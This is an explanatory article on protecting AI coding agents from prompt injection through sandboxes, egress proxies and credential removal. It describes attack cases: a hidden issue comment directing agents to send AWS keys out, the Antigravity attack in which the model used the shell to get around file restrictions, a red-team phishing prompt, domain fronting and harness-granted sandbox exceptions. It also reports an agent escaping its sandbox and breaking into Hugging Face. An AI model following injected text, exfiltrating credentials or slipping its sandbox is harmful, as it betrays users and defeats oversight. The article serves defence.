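# Running AI agents without inherited credentials when they read untrusted text

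## Injected instructions and inherited authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands to other software, such as opening files, running shell commands, fetching web pages and calling online services. Useful work usually requires credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, which prove identity or permission to a service. On most machines the agent inherits these credentials because it runs as an ordinary process under the user's account and can reach whatever that account can reach. Much of the text the agent reads comes from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions where the model will read them, the model follows them as though the user had written them, and the resulting commands run with the user's credentials.

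AI companies have spent several years training models to ignore injected instructions, with considerable success but no guarantee. A different defence assumes that some injections will work and limits what they can achieve. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, its operator puts it in an isolated context and removes the credentials it would otherwise inherit. The case for this defence rests partly on how models process text and partly on a weakness in access control that programmers described decades before language models existed.

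### One channel for instructions and data

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, for instance a shell command. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer, which may take hundreds of turns on a long task.

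After a few turns, the model's input holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and the contents of files and web pages, all in one sequence. Harnesses label the parts, and developers train models to give the labels weight. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the weight they carry is a learned tendency, not a rule enforced by another component. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from because everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

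Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. That fix isn't available for a language model, which receives instructions and data through the same channel. Banning agents from following any instructions they find in content would not work either, because they need to follow some of them. For example, an agent that sets up a software project from its README file is following instructions that somebody else wrote.

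An injection is direct when it arrives in the user's own prompt and indirect when it arrives through content the agent fetches, such as a web page, an email or tool output. Willison separates both from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. Willison warns that developers who confuse injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as a matter of embarrassing output and somebody else's problem.

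### A coding agent and a public issue

Consider a developer who maintains an open-source library on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and runs a coding agent on a work laptop. A stranger has filed a public issue describing a bug. The developer tells the agent to fix the bug, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. The laptop holds five credentials:

- a model API key, which the harness uses to call the model;
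- a GitHub token with write access to all of the developer's repositories;
- a token for a private package registry, where some of the developer's projects get their dependencies;
- keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in a plain text file in the home directory;
- a publishing token, which lets its holder release new versions of the developer's packages to the public.

Four of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, with no further proof of identity. Software signs requests with the AWS keys without sending the secret itself, but anyone with a stolen copy can do the same.

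The issue describes a real bug, but it also contains a comment that GitHub does not display on the page. The comment contains instructions for any AI agent working on the bug to read the AWS file and post its contents to a certain web address, with the explanation that reproducing the bug requires the machine's cloud configuration. The developer sees an ordinary bug report in the browser, while the agent fetches the raw text, which includes the comment.

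### The confused deputy

The agent has the five credentials because it runs as the developer, not because the developer granted them for this task. This is ambient authority, the permission a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, so that naming a resource is enough to act on it. When the agent runs a command that opens the AWS file, the operating system checks whether the developer's account may read the file, and it may. The system doesn't check whether the developer or a stranger's bug report prompted the command.

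Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a similar arrangement went wrong in the late 1970s at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record which language features people used in a file called STAT in the same directory, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned this file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the output overwrote the billing records.

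It is hard to identify a faulty line of code in this story. The routine that wrote debugging output was correct until someone other than its author added the licence. Making the compiler reject all names in SYSX would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there, while rejecting only BILL would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence. The compiler had no way to specify which one a given write should use. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it holds authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority.

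Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before it opened a file. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting. The conditions for opening a file became so complicated that Hardy's last written version used fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

A coding agent is harder to protect than the compiler. The compiler's code kept the user's file name separate from the built-in one, so a careful programmer could have put the call that switches authority on the right line. In an agent, the model would have to choose which authority to use, and the attacker's text influences the model. If the harness required the model to declare on whose behalf it was opening each file, a successful injection would make it declare "for the developer".

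Hardy's preferred remedy, the capability, needs no declaration. A capability is a permission to perform a given operation on a given resource, and a program uses it in place of a name. The compiler would have started with a capability for STAT, and each user would have handed it another for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL has no capability for it to hand over, so no string that user typed could have directed the output there. UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* give the file descriptor as an everyday example. It is a handle to one open file, which a program can use without any general right to open others. The idea is older than Hardy's story, and the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) tentatively traces it to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

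Capabilities provide a mechanism for granting access, and the usual guide to how much to grant is the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, saying that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The laptop gives the agent far more than that. Fixing a bug and proposing the change requires neither the AWS keys nor the publishing token, and the GitHub token covers every repository when the task concerns one. Giving the agent less access would leave the model just as easy to inject, but it would shrink the agent's reach, meaning everything its process can read, change or contact, whether or not the model directs it to.

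### Four steps to a stolen key

For the theft to work, the agent has to read the hidden comment, the model has to interpret it as an instruction, the resulting command has to open the AWS file, and the contents have to leave the machine. If each probability is taken given that the earlier steps have happened, then

P(theft) = P(read) × P(interpret) × P(open) × P(send)

and a zero in any one place makes the whole product zero. The defences on offer act at different places in the chain.

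| Step | What happens in the example | Defences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent fetches the issue, hidden comment included | Scanners that inspect tool output before the model receives it; limits on what the agent may fetch |
| Interpret | The model turns the comment into a tool call | Training against injection; warnings in the operator's instructions |
| Open | A shell command reads the AWS file | Removing the file from the agent's environment; a sandbox's file restrictions; review of each tool call |
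| Send | A web request carries the contents to the attacker | A list of permitted network destinations; review of each tool call |

Scanners, training and automated review of tool calls make an injected instruction less likely to succeed. A sandbox, in which the operating system or a hypervisor restricts file, process and network access, can reduce that probability to zero for the paths it covers. Removing the credential file can do the same. Human review is less reliable than these two measures but more reliable than the first three, and it weakens as people tire of approving prompts.

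A case from November 2025 shows why the qualification about paths matters. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how the security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's AI programming environment. PromptArmor made a web page that posed as an integration guide and hid instructions in it in one-pixel type. The instructions were for the agent to collect code snippets and the AWS keys from a settings file, build them into a web address and visit it. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the settings file because the project had listed it among files to ignore. The model's output then noted that the shell command tool worked at a different level, and the model used that tool to print the file. Antigravity also limited its browser to approved domains, but the default list included a public service on which anyone can log incoming requests. Each barrier covered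 only one of several routes, but the shell could not have printed the AWS keys if they had not been on the machine.

An attacker who only needs to use a credential, without copying it, can skip part of the chain. The hidden comment could contain an instruction to push a change to another of the developer's repositories. The GitHub token would never leave the laptop, and a list of permitted destinations that included GitHub would not stop the request. For the same reason, a credential proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox that adds the real secret to approved requests, is better at preventing copying than misuse.

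### How far training reduces the risk

Developers measure a model's resistance as an attack success rate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against the company's Claude Opus 4.7 on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to between 5% and 6% when attackers had 100 tries and could revise their text based on earlier failures. The earlier Opus 4.5 was much less resistant. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attacks against that model succeeded, as did 63% of attackers who had 100 tries.

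Anthropic has since retired Agent Red Teaming because its models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Anthropic used a harder replacement, which tests only indirect injection, in the system card (safety report) released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Gray Swan built the new test with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

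| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Such rankings are also not reliable from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests of GPT-5.6, Sol had a failure rate of 3.77% and Luna 2.94%, the reverse of the order Anthropic found. In the same tests, Sol's failure rate was about 0.05% for attacks delivered directly in chat, so attacks that arrived through tools and documents were some seventy times as effective.

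Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the next Opus model, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test in the document.

For the developer with the bug report, the closest measurement is the coding test in the Opus 5 card. An automated attacker, tuned on earlier models, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. Those successes fell in 13 scenarios, whereas 45 successes spread at random would have reached about 27. The average rate therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can look for the vulnerable scenarios, and the risk to a developer who happens to be working in one. With scanners inspecting tool output, the success rate dropped to 0.18%, and attacks succeeded in only 4 scenarios.

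Adding a classifier that reviews outgoing tool calls lowers the count further. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode. In an evaluation that it commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That is the best published result for a coding agent on a developer's machine. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the upper bound is nearer 4%.

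Willison, who would like to see more independent confirmation, raised an attack that seems hard for any such classifier to catch. A project's instructions say to fetch some model files with a certain package before running the tests. The package is malicious and sends out whatever data it can find. The agent issues only commands that thousands of projects legitimately require, and the theft happens inside code that the model never reads. The developer in the example likewise asked the agent to run the tests.

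PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which covers long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, also reports that attacks in its benchmark have succeeded against frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in the result. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers who adapted to their target got past all twelve defences tested. That study predates the latest models, and so does OpenAI's admission, recalled in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, that the problem may never be fully solved. The newer figures weaken any claim that injection succeeds routinely against the best models, but they do not refute the narrower claim that it sometimes succeeds.

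The risk from an injection that only sometimes works depends on the number of tries. Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, because real attackers cannot tune against the target and risk detection each time they repeat an attack. But an attacker can reach many agents without repeating anything, by placing the text in one public issue or web page. At a success rate of 0.2% per reading, a text that a thousand agents read would produce two successful injections on average. One success can also outweigh many failures, because an attacker who copies a key keeps the copy. Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Anthropic's engineers report better rates than that, but still write that protection in the model "can't stand alone".

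### When the user delivers the injection

In all these tests, the malicious text comes from somewhere other than the user. In February 2026, an internal exercise at Anthropic tested a case where the user supplied it. A researcher on the company's red team, which attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, sent an employee a phishing email asking them to paste a prompt into Claude Code and run it. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps included reading the AWS credentials file, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

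The result of 24 out of 25 comes from one well-made prompt and is not a general rate, and Anthropic does not say which model it used. A classifier of user intent compares what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do, and flags a mismatch. Here there was no mismatch, because the user had explicitly asked the agent to read and send the file. A more accurate classifier would have confirmed the match with more confidence. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

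An alternative is to block any command that sends a credentials file to an unfamiliar address, whoever asked for it. But this rule depends on files and destinations rather than intent, and a reviewer that has to recognise the file's contents in transit will struggle if the agent has encoded them as the prompt instructed. Anthropic says two controls would have worked: restrictions on outgoing traffic, and file boundaries that keep the AWS directory out of reach. Both apply the same rule from outside the model.

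This case is only slightly different from the bug report. If the developer pastes the raw text of the issue into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it, the stranger's comment arrives as the user's own words, and any defence that depends on telling the two apart no longer works. People can also copy malicious text to new places after an attack. Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack, their internal chat service, to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

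### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, instructions in the untrusted content can make it send the private data out. Willison's example is similar to the bug report. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues, which anyone may file, read the user's private repositories, and create pull requests, so a single tool met all three conditions. Researchers showed that a planted issue could make an agent leak private data through a pull request.

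The remedy is to remove one of the three, but two of them are hard to remove for a coding agent. The developer wants the agent to read the issue, so the untrusted content stays. Willison generally favours cutting external communication because it is the least damaging to lose, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outgoing requests. A coding agent can't lose it entirely, because it has to open a pull request, and anyone can read a pull request on a public repository. An injected instruction could have the agent paste the AWS keys into a test file and publish them as part of the fix, using only destinations the task already requires.

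That leaves private data, and credentials are the private data this task can most easily do without. An agent has to read a library's source code to repair it, but it doesn't need a cloud key. Removing credentials also helps with harms that the trifecta leaves out. Stealing data requires sending it somewhere, but an agent can delete a repository or release a poisoned package without sending out any secret. The Agents Rule of Two, which McKerchar presents as a generalisation of Willison's idea, covers these cases by replacing the ability to communicate with the ability to change things outside the agent. It says an agent should have at most two of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems and the ability to make such changes. The bug fix needs the first and the third, so under this rule the agent should not have access to sensitive systems.

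McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, says the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations. Signs of real attempts are modest but growing. A Google study of public web pages found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. McKerchar recommends treating the model as already compromised and relying on controls outside it, much as security teams a decade ago stopped counting on keeping all malware out. On the developer's laptop, that means starting the agent without access to the AWS file. The first step is to isolate the agent's process, because moving the file is not enough if the process can still search the home directory, read another program's memory or request a new key from a local service.

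## The sandbox boundary: files, processes and network

To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the machine. A sandbox can limit an agent by restricting what the host's kernel will do for the agent's process, or by giving that process a different kernel to call. Both limits also apply to every program the process starts, regardless of what text led the model to issue the command.

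*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) divides the boundary into a host side and a network side. The host side protects the developer's files and programs. The network side stops data from leaving the sandbox and stops a hijacked agent from attacking other machines. Of 68 coding-agent users Prasakis surveyed, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. This figure is only a rough indication, because the respondents came from Prasakis's own professional network, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech.

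### Restrictions in the host's kernel

The lightest sandboxes use features built into the operating system. On macOS, the Seatbelt framework attaches a policy to a process, and the kernel checks the process's file and network operations against it. On Linux, the usual tool is bubblewrap, which starts a program inside new namespaces. A namespace is a private view of a resource the kernel manages. Bubblewrap begins with an empty filesystem, and the caller adds chosen directories to it. A process namespace hides the programs running outside, and a network namespace leaves the sandboxed program with no network except a connection to itself. The caller can also add a seccomp filter to block particular system calls.

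Bubblewrap's maintainers describe it as a tool for building sandboxes, not a finished sandbox, and say the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the caller passes. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both rely on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, so most of their protection comes from the policies they supply. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. When it is on, shell commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but by default they can still read almost the entire computer, including credential files. If the developer with the bug report turned on the sandbox with its default settings, shell commands could still read the AWS file.

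A container uses the same kernel features, along with control groups, which cap memory and processor time. It usually has its own filesystem, so the developer's home directory is absent unless somebody adds it. This is a safer starting point than exposing the developer's whole disk and blocking some paths. But code in a container still calls the host's kernel directly, and one exploitable flaw in the kernel code behind any permitted system call can let an attacker take over the host.

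Blocking more system calls reduces this exposure but also breaks software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A coding agent has to run whatever tests and build tools a project uses, so its filter has to be permissive.

### A separate kernel

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, places a substitute kernel between the program and the host. This substitute, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls in the language Go. When a sandboxed program requests its own process number, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry answers from its own table, without involving the host's kernel. Other operations do need the host, such as reading a file stored there. For those, the Sentry makes a call of its own from a short permitted list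 and never forwards the program's. A helper process manages the files and passes the Sentry file descriptors, the everyday capabilities described earlier.

To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, according to gVisor's developers. gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls and is incompatible with programs that need Linux features the Sentry lacks.

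A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel on virtual hardware, and the processor enforces the separation between guest and host. Malicious code that takes over the guest kernel must still defeat the hypervisor or the virtual machine monitor, the program that emulates devices such as disks and network cards, to reach the host.

Virtual machines traditionally took seconds to start and used a lot of memory. Amazon built Firecracker to avoid this in its Lambda and Fargate services, which run many customers' code on the same servers. Firecracker can boot a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, according to Anthropic's guide to deploying agents. This makes it practical for an operator to create a machine for each task and destroy it afterwards.

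Firecracker's designers left out most of what a general-purpose virtual machine monitor contains, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. QEMU, a widely used alternative, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and supports over 40 emulated devices. Agache and colleagues put Firecracker at about 50,000 lines, with only network and disk devices, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Firecracker gives the guest a raw virtual disk instead of access to the host's filesystem, because filesystem code is large and complex. In case an attacker takes over the monitor anyway, a wrapper called the jailer confines it with namespaces and a filter that permits only 24 system calls and a short list of device-control operations.

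| Boundary | Shared with the host | What an attacker has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and every file the policy leaves readable | A gap in the policy, or one flaw in the host's kernel |
| Container | The kernel and any mounted folders | A configuration mistake, or one flaw in the host's kernel |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, but only through the Sentry; any mounted folders | The Sentry and the host's kernel |
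| Virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor and monitor, and any mounted folders | The hypervisor or monitor, usually after the guest kernel |

This ordering from weakest to strongest is a rule of thumb. gVisor's *Security Model* disputes that virtual machines are automatically safer, because the code that emulates a device can be more complex than a system call, and the monitor often runs with no sandbox of its own. Firecracker addresses both points, but a desktop virtual machine may not. Prasakis chose virtual machines for SideKernel but says that how they compare with Seatbelt depends on the threat model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends gVisor or lightweight virtual machines over ordinary containers for agents that run generated code on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. It also recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, so that nothing carries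 over from one user to the next.

In most prompt injection attacks, however, the attacker doesn't need to break any of these barriers. If the AWS file is inside the sandbox and the network is open, the agent can read and send it without a kernel exploit. So what the operator lets into the sandbox matters more than the choice of technology. Kernel separation matters when a malicious package carries an exploit or the model finds one itself. Prasakis cites a case of the latter, in which an OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and the local network, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

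### Mounted folders and symbolic links

A coding agent needs the project's files, so the operator mounts the project folder, which makes it appear inside the sandbox. A read-only mount is enough for an agent that only reviews code. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, also offers a mode in which the agent can change files but not delete them. The operator can also use an overlay filesystem, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer for the developer to inspect and then apply or discard. All of these mounts also give the agent access to anything else in the folder, such as a settings file that contains a password.

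A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another path, can let an agent reach files outside the folder it is allowed to use. Suppose the harness allows any request whose path is inside the project folder. If a link in that folder redirects to the developer's home directory, a path through the link passes the check, but the operating system opens a file outside the project. Anthropic says it dealt with this hazard in Cowork. The harness has to resolve the link first and then check the path it leads to.

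A symbolic link poses less risk to a program confined to its own filesystem, because the kernel looks for the link's target inside the sandbox, where the home directory does not exist. The main risk is from programs outside the sandbox that open files on the agent's behalf. They can reach the whole disk, so a mistake in their path checks makes them confused deputies, programs that can be tricked into using their access for the agent.

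### Controlling outgoing traffic

Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. Codex turns network access off by default, which is the simplest form of control, but the agent in the example has to download dependencies and open a pull request. Where some access is necessary, the designs that Anthropic and OpenAI describe work in roughly this way:

1. The sandbox removes the direct route to the network. On Linux, the agent's network namespace has no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. A container can run with no network and reach the proxy through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, and a virtual machine can use a similar channel to its host.
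2. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and handles all outgoing requests. Environment variables tell programs where to find it. A program that ignores them, as most database drivers do, gets no connection at all.
3. The proxy denies everything by default. Its allowlist, the list of permitted destinations, starts empty.
4. For each connection, the proxy compares the requested hostname with the allowlist. If the host isn't there, the proxy refuses, or the harness seeks approval from the user or a classifier.
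5. The proxy looks up the network address behind a permitted name and refuses addresses that lead back to the local machine. It also refuses the metadata address on cloud servers, where programs can often obtain credentials.

Malicious code can't connect directly because the sandbox has no direct route to the network. If the operator only set the environment variables, the code could ignore them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that the address check is weaker than the other controls, because an attacker who controls a domain may be able to change the address behind its name between the check and the connection. Where that is a realistic threat, OpenAI advises adding controls at a lower level of the network.

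An allowlist works well against simple theft. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example much like the bug report, in which a GitHub issue contains an instruction to run a script that sends the latest commit message to an outside server. If that server is not on the list, the request fails even if the agent runs the script.

Encryption limits what the proxy can inspect. Almost all web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. To make an encrypted connection through a proxy, a program first sends the proxy the hostname, and the proxy opens a tunnel and passes encrypted data in both directions. The proxy can record the hostname, the time and the amount of data, but it can't read the rest of the web address, the type of request, the credential attached or the content. If GitHub is on the list, the proxy can't distinguish fetching the issue from pushing a change to another repository,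 and stolen data can leave through an approved domain.

The proxy also relies on the program to name its real destination. In a technique called domain fronting, a program gives the proxy a permitted domain name, then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This can work when the same provider serves both sites. Anthropic acknowledges that code in Claude Code's sandbox could reach unlisted hosts this way.

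A proxy that terminates TLS can read much of what encryption would otherwise hide from it. The operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust the proxy as if it were the destination server. The proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again before forwarding it. It can then apply rules to specific pages or operations, but the operator must manage certificates for every tool in the sandbox.

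Restricting the types of request an agent can make may protect less than it appears to. Codex's cloud version can limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. But the attack on Antigravity put the stolen keys into a web address, and visiting an address requires only a GET request. Long lists of allowed domains also weaken network restrictions. OpenAI's optional preset for common dependencies has about 70 domains, including GitHub, GitLab and several package registries where strangers can open accounts and publish.

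### Inside or outside the boundary

Which of the agent's actions the sandbox covers depends on whether the harness, which runs the agent loop, is inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox wraps only shell commands. The harness, its file and web tools, and the local connectors that link it to other services all run outside. A sandbox rule that keeps shell commands away from a file therefore does not stop the file-reading tool, and the sandbox's allowlist does not restrict the web-fetching tool. Antigravity had the opposite gap, since its file tool respected the restriction but its shell did not. A developer can write matching permission rules for Claude Code's other tools. For agents that will run unattended, Anthropic recommends putting the whole process in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, which applies the Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to everything.

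A harness outside the boundary may also be able to grant exceptions. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can request a retry outside it. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier decides, or the retry goes ahead without review. If the developer wrote a rule that lets a routine command run without prompting, that rule also approves the command's retry outside the sandbox.

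This makes the harness a target. An attacker can escape the sandbox without a kernel flaw if injected text leads the model to make a plausible request for an exception and the harness uses its own authority to lift the restriction. Human approval is a weak safeguard here, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Claude Code has a setting that disables these unsandboxed retries. By default, it also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, but a separate setting makes it exit instead.

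The first version of Cowork avoided the problem by running the agent loop inside the virtual machine, so that no process outside could grant an exception. However, a loop inside the boundary needs a credential there to call the model, unless a proxy supplies one.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop onto the host, because the whole product had become unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal, since code still runs inside the virtual machine, which controls the files and networks that code can reach. That is a good argument only for shell commands and generated code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, file access, web fetches and local connectors run on the host in local sessions, restricted by the application's own permission system. A flaw in those permission checks would expose the host even if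 the virtual machine remained secure.

An agent loop that runs outside the sandbox is easier to defend if it has no way to run arbitrary commands on the host. For unattended work on untrusted text, it is safer to keep the loop and its tools inside the sandbox and the enforcement outside. In Cowork's cloud sessions, for example, the loop and the code share a temporary sandbox, and all traffic passes through a proxy that nothing in the sandbox can reconfigure.

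### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic has used a different boundary for each of three products. They differ most in what a compromised agent could still touch.

| Product | Boundary | Still within a compromised agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution in the claude.ai chat service | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, discarded after the session | Files in that session and any connected services |
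| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Seatbelt or bubblewrap around shell commands on the developer's machine | Most readable files, the writable project folder, permitted hosts, and whatever the unsandboxed tools may do |
| Cowork's original desktop design | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Mounted folders, permitted hosts and any connected services |

The claude.ai container keeps the agent off the user's computer, so the main concern there is protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and keeping customers isolated from each other. Claude Code has the widest reach because developers want it to work with their own files and tools. Anthropic's comparison of the three lists the local workspace as the extent of Claude Code's potential damage. Sandboxed commands can write only there by default, but they can read far more, and an agent that can read a key can steal it.

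Anthropic gave Cowork the stronger local boundary because a developer can usually judge whether a shell command is safe, but the office workers who use Cowork shouldn't have to. Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, and local execution remains only for existing desktop deployments.

### How boundaries have failed

In Anthropic's experience, hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor have been dependable, and the failures were in parts it built around them. The most consequential was in a custom allowlist proxy. Established components have survived years of attack by well-resourced adversaries, while a new proxy or permission check may have been checked for flaws only by its own developers. Anthropic therefore concentrated its security reviews on the newer parts.

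A harness can also create a security flaw by doing things in the wrong order. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the clearest case, Claude Code started up and read a project's settings, which could name commands to run, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying that work until after the user accepts.

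Misconfiguration can make a sound sandbox ineffective. Giving a sandboxed process access to the control socket of Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively gives it control of the host, because it can have Docker start a new container with access to the host's files. Bubblewrap's maintainers warn of a similar risk from D-Bus, a Linux messaging system, and say that anything mounted into a sandbox might help an attacker gain privileges.

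Some attacks succeed without crossing the boundary. The agent writes a file in the project folder, as it is allowed to, and a program on the host, such as an editor, Git or a Python tool, later treats the file as settings or code. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes seven findings by the security firm Pillar. The causes included project settings that work as code, incomplete lists of forbidden actions, lists of "safe" commands that ignored the commands' arguments, and privileged background services outside the sandbox.

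Claude Code and Codex make some paths in the project read-only, including parts of Git's own directory and the agent's settings. NVIDIA advises blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. These measures help, but no list covers every file that every tool on a developer's machine might run. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime also builds its list of protected paths at launch, so it does not cover repositories that the agent creates later. A developer still has to review what the agent wrote before opening or running it on the host.

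### The bug fix inside a sandbox

Suppose the developer runs the whole agent process, including the harness, in an operating-system sandbox. The policy hides the home directory except for the library's repository and the agent's own settings. All traffic goes through a proxy that permits three hosts: the model provider, GitHub and the public package registry that hosts the library's dependencies.

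The theft described in the hidden comment now fails at two points. The command can't open the AWS file, and the proxy refuses the connection to the attacker's address. The result is the same if a malicious dependency attempts the theft while the tests are running, because the restrictions cover every process that the agent starts. The following remain within reach:

- the repository, including its history and any secrets that somebody once committed to it;
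- files in the repository that programs on the host will later open or run;
- the model API key, which the harness still needs;
- every repository that the GitHub token can change, because the agent needs a token to open the pull request and the proxy cannot read what it does with it;
- the public package registry, where the proxy can't distinguish downloading a dependency from releasing a poisoned version;
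- any environment variables that the agent inherited at launch, which could include the publishing token that such a release requires.

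## Removing inherited credentials before the agent starts reading

A sandbox limits the files and networks an agent can reach, but the agent's process can still inherit a credential, or a folder the agent needs can contain one. To remove inherited credentials, an operator has to check the environment the agent starts with, the files it can open, the local services that answer its requests, and the network around it. In each of these places, the obvious fix tends to miss a copy of a credential.

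### Environment variables

Every process has a list of named values called environment variables, and by default each program it starts receives a copy. Developers often keep keys there because command-line tools look for them under standard names. If the developer with the bug report has set the publishing token in a terminal and starts the agent from that terminal, the harness receives the token, and so do every shell command it runs and every program the tests start. A short command prints the whole list.

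A harness can filter the list of environment variables before it starts a command. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex's command-line version does this. Codex starts with the full list, a minimal set or nothing. It can then drop variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, apply the user's own exclusions and list of permitted names, and set any values the user has specified. Filtering by name can still miss credentials. For example, a variable called DATABASE_URL often contains a database password, but its name includes none of those three words.

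Bernstein, an open-source tool that launches other coding agents, drops every environment variable except a basic set and the few that a particular agent needs, which for Claude Code means only the Anthropic API key. Listing permitted variables is safer than listing forbidden ones because if the operator omits a necessary variable, a tool stops working and somebody notices, whereas omitting a secret from a forbidden list causes no visible problem.

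Claude Code has an optional setting that strips credentials from the environment of every program it starts. The setting recognises credentials by name or value, but Anthropic says it leaves GitHub tokens and proxy settings in place. In the bug-fix example, the GitHub token can be used to change every repository the developer owns. Proxy settings can also contain a secret, because Claude Code accepts a corporate proxy address that includes a username and password.

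Filtering a command's environment does not clean the environment of the harness that started it. Linux presents each process's starting environment as a file, which other processes under the same user account can usually read. If the harness holds the model API key in its own environment, a command with a clean environment could still read the key from the harness's file. Unsetting the variable in the running harness doesn't help, because the file normally keeps showing the original values. Running commands in a process namespace that excludes the harness prevents this. Otherwise, the harness has to get the key some way other than through its starting environment.

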